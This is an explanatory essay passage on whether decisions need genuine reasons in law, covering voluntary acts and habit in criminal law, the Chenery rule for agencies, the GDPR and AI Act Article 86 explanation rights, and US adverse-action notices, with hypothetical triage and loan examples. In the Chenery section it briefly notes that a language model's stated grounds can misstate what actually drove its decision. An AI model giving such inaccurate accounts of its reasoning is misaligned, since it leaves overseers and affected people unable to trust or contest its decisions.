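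Most crimes require a voluntary act, so a defendant might say that training took over and there was no such act to justify. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures, doesn't count reflexes, convulsions, movements during sleep or conduct under hypnosis as voluntary. It also excludes any other bodily movement that is not a product of the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual". A habitual movement can therefore be voluntary even if the person gives it no thought. A driver who takes her usual turning on autopilot and hits a cyclist can't claim that she didn't act.

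The Code doesn't mention trained reflexes. A knee that jerks under a doctor's hammer is clearly a reflex in the Code's sense. When an officer has practised drawing and firing thousands of times, the act is better treated as habitual, though the officer may call it a reflex, because it serves a purpose and the officer can usually hold fire. This second reason is close to Pollard's test of whether a person controls a habit.

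Courts have been unsympathetic to defendants who say they acted too fast or too automatically. In the Australian case *Ryan v The Queen* (1967), Ryan was robbing a service station and pointed a loaded rifle at the attendant while trying to tie him up. The attendant moved suddenly and the rifle went off, killing him. Ryan said he had pressed the trigger by reflex, but the High Court upheld his murder conviction. Justice Windeyer doubted that an act is involuntary just because the mind worked quickly and on impulse.

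In an English case from 1992, a lorry driver strayed onto the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. An expert said that the monotony of the road had put him into a state of "driving without awareness", in which he could still steer. The Court of Appeal ruled that this could not amount to automatism, a defence that requires a total loss of voluntary control.

A voluntary act is only one part of a crime. Under the Model Penal Code, someone is reckless only if they are aware of a serious risk and ignore it, but they can be negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have. People acting from habit often don't notice risks, so they may be negligent without being reckless.

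Courts can also look at an earlier choice. In *People v. Decina* (1956), New York's highest court allowed the prosecution of a man who had killed four children when he had an epileptic seizure at the wheel. He couldn't control the seizure, but he had known he was liable to have one and had chosen to drive. By the same reasoning, a nurse who knows she favours men who resemble a dead patient can't excuse her next mistake by saying she acted without thinking.

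To claim self-defence under the Code, a person must have believed that force was immediately necessary, but need not have weighed the alternatives. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes explained why in *Brown v. United States* (1921): "Detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife."

Suppose an officer's training leads her to fire when a man reaches quickly into his coat, and he really is drawing a gun. If she saw a threat and fired because of it, her speed doesn't count against her. If she would have fired at any quick movement, whatever she took it to be, she is close to Dadson's position, because her shot was not a response to the danger that might have justified it. Learned behaviour can therefore satisfy a rule about a person's actual reasons, as long as it responds to the danger. Nobody can prosecute the triage model, so if it caused a death, a criminal court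 would have to examine what its developers and the hospital knew and did.

### Why agencies and lower courts get different treatment

American government agencies have to defend a decision on the grounds they gave when they made it. This rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was overseeing the reorganisation of a company that owned utilities. Some of the company's managers bought its shares during the reorganisation, and the SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders. The SEC's stated reason was that judges had long forbidden people in positions of trust to make such purchases.

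The Supreme Court found that judges had established no such rule. The SEC's lawyers then argued that its experience of reorganisations could support the order. The Court wouldn't consider that argument, because the SEC had not relied on its experience when it made the order. Congress had entrusted the judgement to the SEC, and a court that upheld the order on a new ground would be making the judgement itself. The Court sent the case back to the SEC, which reached the same result, this time citing its experience. In 1947 the Court upheld the new order.

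The Chenery rule concerns the reasons an agency states, which may differ from its actual reasons. Courts seldom question officials about what was in their minds. There are exceptions, such as *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The government said it wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court concluded from the records that this explanation was contrived, and sent the decision back to the agency.

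If an experienced official refuses applications at a glance and leaves the lawyers to find reasons later, the refusals fail the Chenery test, however good they are. If the official writes down a ground with each refusal, a court will normally judge that ground without asking whether it motivated the official. A language model's decisions could pass in the same way if the model produced a written ground with each one and the agency adopted that ground as its own. The experiments on self-explanation show how easily such a ground could misstate what led to the decision, but the agency would still have to defend it and couldn't switch to a better one in court.

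When a higher court reviews a lower court, it can often uphold a correct result even if the judge below gave a bad reason. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937) and repeated it in *Chenery*. If the law entitles one side to win, sending the case back would only lead the lower court to enter the same judgment again. An undeliberated decision could easily meet this standard, which requires only a good reason that the record supports. But the higher court may have to send the case back if the result depends on facts that a jury has to find, or on a choice left to the trial judge's discretion.

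This complicates the analogy that Babic and colleagues draw between a black box system and a trial judge whose reasons are reviewed. Reviewing courts sometimes care even less about the original reasoning than the analogy suggests, but they are much stricter with agencies. The difference depends on whether the question has one right answer that anyone can supply. For example, a heart attack should be treated before a stomach ache that can safely wait, and it matters little who works out the reason or when.

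A kidney queue is more like the SEC's decision, because somebody has to choose between helping the patients most likely to die soon and gaining the most years of healthy life. If the hospital made that choice only after Tom complained, it could pick whichever aim supported the existing queue. The Chenery rule doesn't apply to a private hospital, but it suggests the sensible practice of recording the aim before seeing the ranking.

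### What Europeans can ask about an automated decision

European data protection law gives people a right to the actual reasons for some automated decisions. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic details "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal hard to explain.

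The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them is based solely on automated processing. The Court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, so that she could understand the result and contest it. If the company's actual assessment differed from the one it had given her, it had to explain how it had reached the actual one.

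CK couldn't be expected to follow a complicated formula or a detailed list of every step, so giving her either would not be enough. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse a failure to explain it. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

A learned procedure can meet this standard even if nobody understands how it works internally, because the hospital or company can change one detail at a time and see how the result changes. The reasons found this way are explanatory and needn't be good ones. If Tom's hospital used the system that ranks patients by the length of their notes, telling him "56 people needed a kidney more than you did" would not satisfy the Court's test. The hospital would have to tell him about the notes, which would give him strong grounds for objecting to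 the system.

He would still need a way to check the answer. An expert appointed by the Vienna court in CK's case had proposed giving her the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores produced by the same method. The Court of Justice instead ruled that if a company thinks the required information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally put trade secrets ahead of the person's right to the information.

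The triage nurse doesn't have to explain her decisions under this part of the GDPR, because they aren't automated. But a hospital can't always avoid the duty to explain by having someone sign off on a computer's result. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the same court held that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can apply to decisions that people make with a computer's help. It covers listed "high-risk" systems, including those for emergency patient triage. If a decision based on such a system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for an explanation. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements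 of the decision.

So if a nurse followed the triage model's ranking, the woman could ask what part the model had played. The article requires a true account of the model's role, but it doesn't expressly require the decision to rest on good reasons. It is also unclear how detailed the account of the "main elements" must be. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR, according to an essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

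On its wording, Article 86 already applies, but it is also uncertain how many people can use it yet. The AI Act began to apply generally on 2 August 2026. Just before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the rules for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, which includes the Omnibus changes, marks no amendment to the article. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same general date and also describes the postponement as covering those three sections.

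A hospital could nevertheless argue that it owes the woman nothing. The rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it might say its model isn't legally high-risk yet. Under the Omnibus, the Act also generally won't apply to high-risk systems already in use before those rules take effect unless their design changes significantly from then on, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, that limit covers Article 86 too. It's unclear from the text how these provisions fit together, so the woman would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

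### What American lenders must disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle people who are refused credit to a statement of the principal reasons. As America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains, a lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach the required score. But it doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason.

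The official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, requires the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons. One method it permits for scoring systems is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed, and name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind. In this invented example, the pass mark is 145:

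| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Income | 40 | 42 | 2 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Age of car | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 105 | 147 | 42 |

The rule requires the lender to give its actual reasons soon after the refusal, so it would name the age of the car and the length of residence. It couldn't substitute income just because that sounded more sensible. The interpretation uses the age of a car as an example of a factor that a lender must disclose even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness.

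The same duty applies when a loan officer decides, and the stated reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. An officer who refuses people on instinct has to work out which factors mattered, and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest that the officer may get this wrong. A neural network doesn't give separate points for each factor, so its users have the same problem, but they can test their answer by changing the application and running the network again.

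In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB published guidance on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. In the second document, it told lenders using AI that they couldn't tick reasons on a sample form unless those reasons were specific and accurate. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that the agency withdrew the first document on 12 May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the second among the documents withdrawn that month. Lenders must still state specific reasons, because the Act and the regulation require it.

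The CFPB (2026) has since changed other parts of Regulation B in ways that affect what an applicant can do with the reasons. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the regulation has excluded the "effects test" since 21 July 2026. That test let applicants challenge a neutral-looking rule because it fell more heavily on one group, without proving that the lender meant to discriminate. A woman can still learn that the age of her car counted against her, but even if this factor excludes far more Black applicants than White ones, she can no longer challenge it under Regulation B on that ground alone.
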